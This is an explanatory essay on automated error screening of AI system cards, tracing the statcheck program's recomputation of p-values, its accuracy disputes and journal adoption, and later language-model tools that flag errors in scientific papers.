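# Automated error screening of AI system cards: from statcheck to language models

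## What system cards contain and how an error check is scored

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model and what it found about the model's abilities, behavior and possible dangers. Automated error screening uses software to look for mistakes in these documents. The software may be a fixed program that redoes the arithmetic, or a large language model that reads the text and lists passages that seem to conflict. Both work only from the published document and cannot rerun the tests, so they look for internal inconsistencies, meaning two statements in one document that cannot both be true, such as a score in the text that differs from the same score in a table.

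Model cards are older than system cards and usually shorter. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as structured sheets on a trained model's intended uses, performance and limitations. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an essay from The AI Research Center, says that a model card describes a model, while a system card describes the whole product around it, including its filters, tools and monitoring. The label is not standardised, the essay adds, and companies use it loosely. The second paragraph of the introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) begins "In this model card". Google uses only the name "model card", and the index on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page runs from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4 Argon. The name hardly matters for error checking, because both kinds of document contain test results and claims about them.

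Some developers split the material across several publications. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the company's separate Risk Reports assess the overall danger from all its models, given its safeguards, while a system card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment. Google DeepMind put its analysis of severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro in a separate report.

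### Length and checkable contents

Recent cards differ in length by a factor of about forty. xAI's card for Grok 4.20, from April 2026, has 8 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, has 80. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 has 246, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has 212. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) puts the card for their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 319 pages. A year earlier, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) put an Anthropic card covering both an Opus and a Sonnet model at 122 pages.

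Page counts are only a rough guide to how much work a check takes. The last seven pages of the Fable 5.1 card hold interview questions and a list of blocked web addresses, with nothing to add up or compare. OpenAI also publishes cards as web pages and changes them after release. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has six entries from September alone, so a check applies only to the version the checker read.

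Much of the rest can be checked, and scores are the most common material. A single table in the GPT-5.6 card gives results for seven models in eight categories of disallowed content, 56 numbers in all. OpenAI writes below the table that the new models perform similarly to earlier ones except on gore. A checker can compare that sentence with the table, which supports the exception for gore, where GPT-5.5 has 0.800 and the three new models have 0.708, 0.600 and 0.585.

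Sample sizes can conflict if a developer gives them more than once. For example, OpenAI bases one comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that figure should be the same wherever it recurs. OpenAI also prints 95% confidence intervals (ranges that express the statistical uncertainty of a score) beside the results of one Astra evaluation, and each score should lie inside its own interval. Chart captions give the units. Cards also contain thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards, and the developer's conclusions about whether the model has reached them. Nearly every card compares the new model with earlier ones, in phrases such as "on par with" or "substantially outperforms" that a reader can check against the numbers.

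### Types of internal inconsistency

Most of the inconsistencies a screen might find in a card fall into six types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Text against table | The text gives a refusal rate of 94%. The table has 91% for the same model and test. |
| Chart against caption | The caption describes a rise from the old model to the new one. The new model's bar is the shorter of the two. |
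| Parts against total | A test has 500 tasks: 210 in coding, 180 in mathematics and 120 in science. The parts add up to 510. |
| Summary against body | The executive summary announces gains on all five safety tests. Section 4 describes a loss on one of them. |
| Result against stated threshold | The developer treats any score above 50% as high risk, reports 56%, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. |
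| Wrong model name | A paragraph credits version 1 with a score that every table lists under version 2. |

To compare text with a table, a checker must first establish that two numbers describe the same model, test and settings. It must then allow for rounding. The text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) puts the model 0.8 points below GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 health conversations, while the table beside it lists 62.6% and 63.3%, a gap of 0.7. The text and table can both be right, because scores of 62.56% and 63.34% round to the figures in the table and differ by 0.78 points. This is not an inconsistency under the definition above, but a program that simply subtracts the printed numbers would flag it. A claim made in words can also conflict with a table. xAI's text places Grok 4.20 below the human baseline on a genetic cloning test, but its table places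 the model above that baseline.

Charts are harder to check because the checker must read values off an image, and a program that extracts only a file's text misses the bars. Sums are easy to check, but correct figures can still look wrong, because rounded percentages can add up to 99 or 101 and one task can count in two overlapping categories.

Summaries are hard to check because a summary and the result it covers may be 200 pages apart, and because hedged wording allows exceptions. A claim of improvement on "nearly all" tests can still be true despite one bad result. OpenAI writes near the card's first table of safety scores that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. In the next part of the card, it mentions a regression on hateful image inputs and adds that the drop is not statistically significant. Careful readers could disagree about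 whether these passages conflict, since that depends on whether "on par" covers insignificant drops and whether "all" means the whole card or only the evaluations around that sentence.

Thresholds can cause similar false alarms. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, yet the company classes the result as inconclusive. A checker that compared only the score with the threshold would flag this. Anthropic explains in the same sentence that the test appears saturated, meaning it is so easy that it can't tell strong models apart, and that its targets were simulated people.

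Model names are easy to mix up because developers now release families of models, or one model under two names. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that training produces) but different safeguards, so a card can put the wrong name on a result without any number looking odd. Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair.

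### Consistency, agreement and truth

A reader can ask whether a card is consistent with itself, whether it agrees with other documents, and whether it is true. The answers can differ. Suppose a card gives 91% for a test in both its text and its table, the company's launch announcement gives 93%, and outsiders who repeat the test under the same conditions get 85%. The card is consistent with itself, but it disagrees with the announcement and is probably wrong. Screening for internal inconsistencies addresses only the first question.

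Two system cards can give different scores for what looks like the same model and both be correct, so comparisons across cards need care. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots of those models and may differ from the values in older cards. Sometimes a comparison within one card is impossible because half of the material is in another document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for example, refers readers to another card for limitations and safety policies.

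A consistency check cannot establish that a system card's figures are true. The card is the developer's account of its own tests, and figures from a faulty test can still agree with each other. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation, a mistake that comparing the text with the tables would not necessarily reveal. A consistency check also misses omissions, because an empty section cannot contradict anything. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024 and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those filled in least often.

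Anyone can answer the narrow question of whether a system card contradicts itself by reading the card, without access to the model or help from the developer. If two statements cannot both be true, at least one is false, though it often remains unclear which until the developer looks. Statcheck, a program from 2015, applies the same logic to psychology papers by recomputing their p-values from the other statistics printed beside them.

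### Precision, recall and base rate

A checker outputs a list of flags, which are possible errors that no one has verified yet. Someone must then decide whether each flag is a real error, a false alarm or unclear. This step is called adjudication, and the human time it takes is the verification burden. Several measures describe how good the list is.

Precision is the share of a checker's flags that identify real errors. If a checker raises 20 flags and 15 are correct, its precision is 75%. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, here 25%.

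Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of all real errors that the checker finds. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing which errors the checker missed. Researchers often get round this by planting known errors in a document and counting how many the checker reports.

The base rate is the share of checked items that are actually wrong. It depends on the documents, not the checker, and nobody knows it exactly before checking.

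The false-positive rate is the share of correct items that the checker flags. It equals one minus specificity, the share of correct items that the checker leaves unflagged. OpenAI calls specificity the "true negative rate" when it scores the monitors that read GPT-5.4's reasoning.

Several papers on language models, however, use "false-positive rate" for the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a checker finds 18 of the 20 wrong statements in a set of 2,000. If 10% of its flags are wrong, it raises 2 false alarms, but if it flags 10% of the correct statements, it raises 198. A reader has to check the denominator of each published rate before comparing them.

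Precision follows from the other quantities. Of all the items checked, the share that are wrong and flagged equals recall times the base rate. The share that are correct and flagged anyway equals the false-positive rate times one minus the base rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

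When errors are rare, even a checker that judges most statements correctly can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the same 2,000 statements contain 20 errors, a base rate of 1%, and the checker has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It finds 18 of the 20 errors but also flags 99 of the 1,980 correct statements. Only 18 of its 117 flags are real, so its precision is about 15%, although it judges about 95% of all statements correctly.

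Changing one number at a time shows that precision is low mainly because of the false-positive rate and the rarity of errors. With perfect recall, the checker would find all 20 errors, but precision would rise only to 17%. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, precision would rise to about 65%. If the same checker read documents in which 10% of statements were wrong, precision would reach 67%. Half the flags are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.9% at a base rate of 1% and a recall of 90%. As a rule of thumb, when errors are rare, a checker with good recall needs a false-positive rate no higher than the base rate if most of its flags are to be real.

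Precision measured on one set of documents therefore does not apply to another with a different base rate of errors. A checker will look more precise on a test document in which researchers have planted many errors than it would be on a carefully edited card.

All these rates also depend on what counts as one item. If 0.1% of statements are wrong and errors are independent, about 86% of documents with 2,000 statements contain at least one error, so the base rate is much higher per document than per statement. A checker's precision per document is therefore a poor guide to its precision per flag.

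The answer key can also be wrong. When OpenAI manually reviewed the false positives of its GPT-5.4 monitors, it found many cases in which the monitor had detected something real in the model's reasoning that the grading of the final answers did not count. Planted-error tests have the same weakness. If a checker flags a real mistake that nobody planted, the flag counts as a false alarm unless a person reviews it and corrects the score.

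## 2015 to 2024: statcheck recomputes published p-values

In 2011, Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker were recalculating the statistics in psychology papers by hand. They had found so many errors in one paper from a top journal that they thought the problem must be general, as Michèle Nuijten recounts in *Making error detection easier*, a guest post on the website Retraction Watch. Sacha Epskamp, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, read one of Wicherts and Bakker's papers and wrote statcheck to automate the recalculation. Nuijten, a student in the same degree programme, helped to develop it and later became its maintainer. Statcheck is a free package for R, a programming language for statistics, and it also has a web version.

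### The algorithm

Most conclusions in psychology rest on significance tests. To compare two groups, a researcher computes a test statistic such as t, which expresses the difference between the groups relative to the random variation in the data. The t value and the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the sample size, determine the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below .05. Psychology articles usually print all three numbers. Because the p-value follows from the other two, a reader can check the numbers against each other without the data.

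*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes the four steps by which statcheck recomputes published p-values. An article might, to take an invented example, report "t(28) = 1.95, p = .04", where 28 is the degrees of freedom.

1. Statcheck converts the article from PDF or HTML to plain text. HTML works better, because some publishers' PDFs use small images for signs such as "<" and "=", and these get lost in the conversion.
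2. It searches the text for results in the exact format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes: the test statistic, the degrees of freedom in brackets, then the p-value. The 2015 version recognises t, F, r, χ² (chi-square) and Z, which belong to five common kinds of test.
3. It recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. By default it assumes a two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction. For t(28) = 1.95 the answer is .061.
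4. It compares the two p-values. The article has .04, so statcheck flags an inconsistency. Because .04 is below .05 and .061 is above it, the mismatch changes whether the result counts as significant, and the program marks it as a gross inconsistency.

Statcheck allows for rounding before it flags a result. A printed t of 1.95 could be anything from 1.945 to 1.955 before rounding, which gives a p-value of about .061 to .062, so rounding does not explain the reported p of .04. Rounding can explain other mismatches, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The unrounded t could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05, and p anywhere from .0498 to .0613. Statcheck passes this result because part of that range is below .05. Results printed with fewer decimals therefore pass more easily. Statcheck also passes "t(99) = 1.95, p = .05", where the exact p-value is .054, which rounds to .05 but does not support a claim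 of significance.

The other allowance is for one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction the researcher predicted and so have half the p-value of a two-tailed test. Statcheck searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds one, it passes any result that matches half the recomputed p-value. Half of .061 rounds to .03, so the example would pass if the article reported p = .03 and mentioned a one-tailed test somewhere, but p = .04 would still be flagged. The rule is crude because one mention applies it to every test in the article. In a sample also checked by hand, it removed eight of nine false alarms caused by one-tailed tests but also let six real inconsistencies through.

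A flag does not show which of the three numbers is wrong. An author who types F = 1.203 instead of 12.03 produces a gross inconsistency even though the p-value is right.

### The survey of eight journals

Nuijten and colleagues used statcheck to survey eight psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. They collected 30,717 articles in HTML. Statcheck found test results it could read in 16,695 of them, with 258,105 p-values in all. Of these articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. Of the p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent.

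Journals also compare differently depending on whether one counts articles or p-values. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, but one of the lowest average rates per article, 9.0% of p-values, because its articles report more tests. Errors also seem to cluster, with some authors making many and others few. If each p-value had an independent 9.7% chance of being inconsistent, an article with the median number of results, 11, would contain at least one inconsistency about two-thirds of the time. The survey found them in only half of the articles.

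Most of the inconsistencies were small and had no effect on significance. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the majority are probably accidents, since nobody gains much by reporting .38 as .37. Gross inconsistencies, which change whether a result is significant, were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). The survey cannot explain this difference. Researchers may round p-values down on purpose or check welcome results less carefully, or journals may be more willing to publish mistakes that make a result look significant. The error rate did not rise over the period, and it fell in most of the journals with long records.

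Later surveys with the same program had similar results. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, Etemady and Roettger found at least one inconsistency in 49% of the articles with significance tests in thirteen linguistics journals. In *statcheck*, Nuijten and Polanin (2020) describe a check of 402 meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of earlier studies. Only 87 had results in the text that the program could read, and 39.1% of those contained an inconsistency.

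All these percentages are based on statcheck's flags. Nobody checked the survey's 24,961 inconsistencies one by one, so the findings depend on statcheck's accuracy. That accuracy became an urgent question when the program's results were published for individual, named papers.

### The PubPeer reports

In August 2016, Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral candidate at Tilburg University and a co-author of the survey, began posting statcheck reports on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. He had run the program on more than 50,000 psychology papers and posted one report for each paper. The reports gave the number of results statcheck had read, listed the flagged ones beside the recomputed p-values, and ended with a warning that the results were not definitive and needed to be inspected by hand. Hartgerink's dataset contained 688,112 test results. At the survey's rate of 9.7%,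 that would mean about 67,000 flags, and no one had checked whether they were correct before the reports were posted.

Some researchers disliked the idea at once. One, in a tweet that Motherboard quoted, compared statcheck to plagiarism software and asked whether robot authors would be next. The most formal protest came in October from the executive board of the German Psychological Society, in a statement titled *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016). The board objected that authors did not know their papers were being screened, could not verify the results, and had no chance to comment before publication. It added that a report was difficult to remove from PubPeer even after a flag had turned out to be wrong, and that by then the damage to a researcher's reputation was beyond control. It wanted authors to see the results first and PubPeer to delete false positives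 immediately. It said nobody should use the program in scientific articles or public postings until the rates of false positives and false negatives were clear. It had no objection to authors checking their own papers before submission.

The developers, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), replied five days later in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*. They stressed that the PubPeer project was Hartgerink's own and that statcheck does not upload anything by itself. They said that they had already compared the program with manual checks and published its shortcomings, and that no known bug noticeably changed their estimates of how common errors are. They also defended open discussion because writing to authors privately about errors had never led to a documented correction.

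Hartgerink replied separately two days after that, in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). Hartgerink wrote that authors received an email when a report went up, could comment on it, and were best placed to verify it because they had the raw data. One group of authors had used their report to find wrongly reported degrees of freedom and a typing error, and one of them called it a "great service". Hartgerink also acknowledged that the version behind the reports had systematically misread a certain notation as a chi-square test, in 151 of the 50,845 papers. A rescan with a newer version was under way, and new reports would correct these false positives.

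The emails did not reach everyone. Thomas Schmidt, a professor of experimental psychology in Kaiserslautern whose papers had received reports, noted that the emails seemed to fail when an author had changed universities. A May 2017 postscript to his paper *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) adds that even demonstrably wrong reports were still uncorrected. Schmidt also objected to the use of PubPeer, because the site was known for exposing forged data and readers could not tell whether a report was a friendly reminder or an accusation.

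Each side had a fair objection to the other's approach. Private letters had produced no documented corrections, but the public reports left tens of thousands of authors to judge for themselves whether the reports were right, whether they wanted to or not. Anyone who screens system cards will face the same choice between public and private reporting.

### Corrected p-values

Schmidt's main complaint was that statcheck cannot handle p-values that researchers have deliberately adjusted. Someone who runs many tests will find a few significant results by luck, so statisticians recommend stricter standards for a series of tests than for a single one. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so with five tests, .01 becomes .05. The test statistic and degrees of freedom stay the same and no longer match the printed p-value.

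Other corrections apply to experiments that measure the same people several times. The standard F test for such data assumes sphericity, a certain regularity in the measurements. If the data violate this assumption, researchers can use the Greenhouse-Geisser or Huynh-Feldt method to multiply the degrees of freedom by a factor between zero and one. The F value stays the same, but the p-value rises. Because fractional degrees of freedom are confusing, many authors print the original ones beside the corrected p-value and mention the correction in the text. Schmidt and two co-authors did this in a 2015 article, whose results included "F(3, 21) = 6.47, p = .017". Statcheck recomputed the p-value as .003 and flagged the result.

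The program read 86 of that article's 98 tests and raised 18 flags. Schmidt found that 4 were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. Thirteen of the false alarms were F tests whose printed p-value was higher than the recomputed one, as one would expect after a correction, and the other was a misread chi-square result. In all four real mistakes, the printed p-value was lower. On a second article, statcheck read 51 of 82 tests and flagged 1 real mistake and 16 false alarms. Across both articles, 5 of its 35 flags were correct, a precision of 14%. These articles are an unfavourable sample because they came from a field that uses repeated measurements heavily and from an author with reason to complain. They still show that precision can be very low on one kind of paper even if it is acceptable on average.

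A paper that omits a needed statistical correction may do better in statcheck than one that applies it. Without the correction, the reported test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value match, so statcheck raises no flag. Schmidt was therefore unimpressed by researchers who announced on Twitter that their papers had passed.

How much this matters depends on how common corrections are. In the 2015 survey, Nuijten and colleagues searched their articles for "Bonferroni" and found it in 0.3%, and for "Huynh-Feldt" and found it in 0.03%. Schmidt found "Bonferroni" in 7.6% of about 800 papers in a personal collection, and "Huynh-Feldt" in 0.8%. The developers' own test sample of 49 articles included two with Huynh-Feldt corrections, which would have a chance of about one in 10,000 if the true rate were 0.03%.

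In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the developers conceded that corrections are more common than they had first estimated, but maintained that corrections do not explain the high error rates in psychology. A reanalysis of the survey data by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, which Schmidt summarises, supports them. In about two-thirds of the inconsistencies, the printed p-value was lower than the recomputed one. The usual corrections raise p-values, so they could account for at most the remaining third.

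### Two figures for sensitivity

The same 2017 study contains the developers' most detailed measurements of statcheck's accuracy. They compared it with manual coding and reported a sensitivity (recall) of 85.3% to 100% and a specificity of 96.0% to 100%, depending on the assumptions and settings. Schmidt recalculated the sensitivity from the same data and got 52%, and both results are arithmetically correct.

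A reader's comment on the London School of Economics blog post *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018) gives the counts, citing Schmidt's recalculation. Statcheck read 685 tests. It correctly flagged 29 inconsistencies, missed 5, raised 19 false alarms and correctly passed 632 results. Catching 29 of 34 real inconsistencies gives the developers' lower figure of 85.3%. But the articles contained another 435 tests that statcheck had not recognised, which Schmidt counted and the developers did not. If about 5% of these were inconsistent, as among the tests it did read, statcheck missed another 22 errors and caught only 29 of 56.

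| | Tests that statcheck read | All tests, partly estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 685 | 1,120 |
| Real inconsistencies | 34 | 56 |
| Correctly flagged | 29 | 29 |
| Missed | 5 | 27 |
| False alarms | 19 | 19 |
| Recall | 85.3% | 51.8% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Tests judged correctly | 96.5% | 95.9% |

The gap between 85% and 52% therefore comes almost entirely from the denominator. Schmidt had to assume that unread tests contain errors at the same rate as the others, but this is consistent with the developers' own conclusion in 2015 that the format of a result makes no apparent difference to its error rate. The 85% is the relevant number for an author who can see which results statcheck has read and wants to know how reliable its verdict on those is. An editor who takes a report without flags to mean that a paper has no errors needs the 52%, because a test that the program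 never read looks the same as one that it passed. Recall in the sense used for system cards corresponds to Schmidt's figure. Neither estimate is precise. With only 34 real inconsistencies among the tests that statcheck read, the uncertainty around 85% runs from roughly 70% to 94%.

The scoring of corrected p-values affects precision and specificity more. Suppose an article prints the original degrees of freedom with a corrected p-value and says so. Counting statcheck's flag as a false alarm lowers its precision and specificity, while counting it as a hit, because the three printed numbers do not match, raises both. If all 19 false alarms were of this kind, counting them as hits would raise specificity from 97% to 100%, precision from 60% to 100%, and recall to 91%, though perhaps only some of them were.

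The developers lean towards calling such results inconsistencies. Nuijten and Polanin advise authors to avoid them by reporting the corrected degrees of freedom, or by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests instead of multiplying the p-value. Schmidt thinks the conventional way of reporting is correct. If an inconsistency means two statements that cannot both be true, Schmidt is right about articles that mention the correction, because it explains why the numbers differ. If an article doesn't mention the correction, readers cannot tell a corrected p-value from a typing error.

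Overall accuracy, the figure that reached the public, is the least informative measure. Nature's *‘Spell-Checker for Statistics’ Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature*, a 2023 news story, repeats that the program is right more than 95% of the time. Since about 95% of the tests in the study were consistent, a program that never raised a flag would also have been right about 95% of the time. The precision of 60% is more useful because it shows that about two in five flags were wrong, even though statcheck wrongly flagged only 2.9% of the correct results.

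These rates also allow a rough correction of the 2015 survey. With a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2.9%, a true error rate of about 8% per p-value would produce the 9.7% that statcheck flagged. This assumes that the program performs equally well on both sets of articles, which nobody has shown. An earlier comparison in the survey paper itself suggests a larger overcount. Statcheck flagged 7.2% of the results it read in the 49 test articles, while people who had checked the same articles by hand found errors in 4.3%. Part of that difference arose because statcheck deliberately treats "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value cannot be exactly zero. Reporting errors in psychology are common by any of these estimates, but the exact rate depends on what one counts as an error.

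### Böschen's tests

Böschen (2024) resumed the argument in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, testing the program on 187 short strings of text instead of real articles. Statcheck correctly handled ten results in standard format. The next 52 strings had the form "A(12)=.3, p<.05", with each upper- and lowercase letter of the alphabet in turn as the name of the test. Statcheck detected 46 of them and treated 43 as chi-square tests, though none were. When Böschen added a superscript marker and a 2 to each letter, the program treated all 52 as chi-square tests, including R², a common measure of how well a statistical model fits.

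The last 21 strings represented ways of reporting results that statcheck could not read. It missed a test with a semicolon in place of the comma, one with square brackets around the degrees of freedom, and one with an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. Many of these are ordinary variations, and guidelines increasingly encourage authors to report effect sizes. Others are typing errors. Böschen argues that a spellchecker for statistics should catch those, but some typos make statcheck miss the whole result. Böschen recommends against using statcheck on single manuscripts or whole literatures.

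The tests demonstrate real bugs, but they do not measure how often these matter. Most letters of the alphabet never appear as the name of a test, so 43 misreadings out of 52 is not an error rate for real articles. The 151 papers that Hartgerink reported were 0.3% of the total, although that count covers only one notation in an old version of statcheck. Böschen also wrote a competing program, which detected all 187 strings. The paper also contains a small inconsistency, which statcheck could not have found because the numbers are in ordinary sentences. It reports that statcheck detected 43 of 52 strings in one test, then lists eight that it did not detect, which makes 51.

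The developers had acknowledged most of these limits long before. Nuijten wrote in the Retraction Watch post that they had restricted the program to exact APA format because the exceptions would otherwise be endless, and that they never expected it to match a manual search. The statcheck website warns users that the program may flag one-tailed tests and corrected results, and that it can make mistakes. In their 2016 letter, the developers responded to the problem of misread chi-square tests by citing Nuijten's extra analysis of the survey data, which left out the affected results. They maintained that the estimates did not change noticeably. Böschen replies to such defences that the bugs remain. According to the paper, the 2023 update fixed none of those Böschen had pointed out in 2021.

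### Use by journals before publication

During this dispute, journals began to run statcheck on papers before publication. Nuijten told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, that *Psychological Science* was using it on submitted manuscripts. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* made it a standard part of peer review. In 2017 the European open-access publisher PsychOpen announced that it was running the program on every research article it had accepted and asking authors to correct any inconsistencies before their articles appeared.

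False alarms do much less harm in this setting. An author who receives a wrong flag from an editor can explain the correction in a sentence, and nobody else sees it. The author also has the data and can resolve real errors quickly. Even the critics of the PubPeer reports mostly accepted this use. The German Psychological Society had suggested that authors scan their own papers, and Schmidt thought the program could find typing errors that remained in a manuscript after careful manual checking.

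In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024), Nuijten and Wicherts tested whether using statcheck in peer review reduces errors. Following a preregistered analysis plan, they compared the two journals above with two similar ones that had not adopted the program, before and after its introduction. The comparison covered more than 7,000 articles with over 147,000 test results. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used statcheck, as did the subset that changed whether a result was statistically significant. Nuijten and Wicherts call this preliminary support for the idea that statcheck reduces errors.

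The comparison of four journals is the best available evidence that routine screening works, but the journals chose whether to adopt statcheck, and those that did may have improved for other reasons. *Psychological Science*, for instance, had also started to award badges to articles with public data, which could have made authors more careful. The errors were also counted by statcheck itself. Böschen points out that a result can pass because the program does not recognise it, so an author who rewrites a flagged result in a format statcheck cannot read lowers the error count without correcting anything. Authors who start to print corrected degrees of freedom also lower the count, by removing false alarms. A manual check of a sample of articles from all four journals would help to separate these effects from real corrections.

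### The reporting format

Statcheck depends on the APA format, which psychologists had adopted for other reasons. The format puts the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value side by side in a fixed order, so a simple text search can find them. The program can check them because the p-value can be computed from the other two. In a guest post, Nuijten wrote that a very specific reporting standard is the only essential requirement for extending statcheck to other fields. The developers found that few journals outside psychology used the APA format, so they limited their survey sample to psychology.

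An automated check can fail even when an article reports redundant numbers, if those numbers are far apart. The GRIM test, also from psychology, checks whether a reported average is possible given the sample size. For example, the average of 20 whole numbers can be 3.45 but not 3.47. In a Leiden University thesis, Pleunes used a language model to automate both statcheck and GRIM. The statcheck version worked well enough for practical use, but the GRIM version missed most cases, largely because articles scatter the necessary details across the text.

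System cards have no common format of this kind, and most of their scores appear without other numbers from which a program could recompute them. One exception is a score reported with a confidence interval. If a developer reports that a model solved 80% of 400 tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 84%, and a program could compare this with the printed interval. The program would need to find the sample size beside the score and know which of several methods the developer used to calculate the interval.

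## 2024 and 2025: language models look for errors in papers

In 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household items, including kitchen utensils. Its authors estimated that a person who cooked with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of a flame retardant called BDE-209. They compared this with the reference dose of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which is 7,000 nanograms a day per kilogram of body weight. For an adult of 60 kilograms they put the reference dose at 42,000 nanograms a day, so the estimated intake came to 83% of it. The correct product is ten times higher:

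7,000 ng per kg × 60 kg = 420,000 ng

The estimated intake was therefore only about 8% of the reference dose. *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) gave the correct value and withdrew the statement that the intake would approach the reference dose, but said the mistake did not affect the paper's overall conclusion.

Finding this mistake takes no knowledge of chemistry, because the dose per kilogram, the body weight and their stated product are inconsistent with each other. Statcheck could not have found it, because the numbers are not part of a significance test. A language model can extract the numbers from the text, use the units to work out that the dose should be multiplied by the weight, and calculate the product.

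The paper also contained a different kind of mistake, a misreading of a formula from another group's 2018 study. *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2025), the second correction, lowered the intake estimate from 34,700 to 7,900 nanograms a day, about 2% of the reference dose. A checker with only the 2024 paper would probably have missed this mistake, because finding it required knowing what the earlier study's formula meant.

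### The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError

Steve Newman started the Black Spatula Project in response to the multiplication mistake, which the project's website says even an AI reviewer could catch. Its aim was to find out how many errors language models could detect in scientific papers, how serious they were, and which models and instructions worked best. Volunteers organised on WhatsApp and Discord, tested models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and collected the results in shared spreadsheets. By early 2025 they had analysed about 500 papers for 15 cents to several dollars each, according to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which is based on a Nature report.

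Heise online reports a false alarm rate of around 10% for the project but does not give the denominator. If 10% of the flags were wrong, precision was about 90%, higher than in any of the formal tests other researchers ran in 2025. But the figure can only cover flags that somebody had checked, and Newman told Nature that finding experts to check them was the project's biggest bottleneck.

YesNoError, founded by Matt Schlicht, worked on a much larger scale, processing more than 37,000 papers in two months. Its software ran several o1-based agents on each paper, each looking for a particular type of error, and then merged their findings. The company listed the papers with supposed errors on its website, although nobody had yet checked most of them.

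yesnoerror's most common flags concerned writing. An early 2025 copy of its website, *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*, lists 40,318 processed papers, of which 1,333 (3.3%) had at least one flag. Of the flagged papers, 1,256 had a flag for writing and 180 had one for mathematics. Several entries concern misspellings of a drug's name. Another concerns leftover formatting code after brand names, which the software probably introduced when it converted the file. The website's counts by source add up to 43,692 papers instead of 40,318, perhaps because some papers were in more than one archive.

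YesNoError also had a cryptocurrency token, YNE, which according to CoinDesk lets users request priority reviews of papers. The company planned to work with ResearchHub, which pays researchers in its own cryptocurrency for tasks such as reviewing, to find people to check the flags. The price of YNE did not depend on whether the flags were right. In July 2025 it rose by more than 80% in a day. In *YNE surges 80% after Yesnoerror integrates Grok 4, partners with Anthropic*, Gitonga (2025) attributed the rise to AI-related news about the company.

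Mass screening with language models drew the same objection as the 2016 PubPeer reports, that unchecked flags can harm authors who have made no mistake. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025), a study that grew out of the Black Spatula Project, advised developers not to post model-written reviews online until they have carefully checked them for false positives.

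Better models have not removed this problem. In November 2026 a widely shared post on X announced nearly 1,000 major errors in astrophysics papers, identified with Claude Opus 5.5. The post's website listed 872. The post mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that most of these got only a shallow screen for things like plagiarism and chatbot residue, and that the 872 errors came from 659 papers. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first item on the list concerned a claim that simulations match observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. Durrett concludes that people ended up spending their time fixing the AI's errors. A handful of flags, chosen because Torrey knew the papers, cannot establish the precision of the whole list,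 but they show that the website counted some matters of scientific judgement as major errors.

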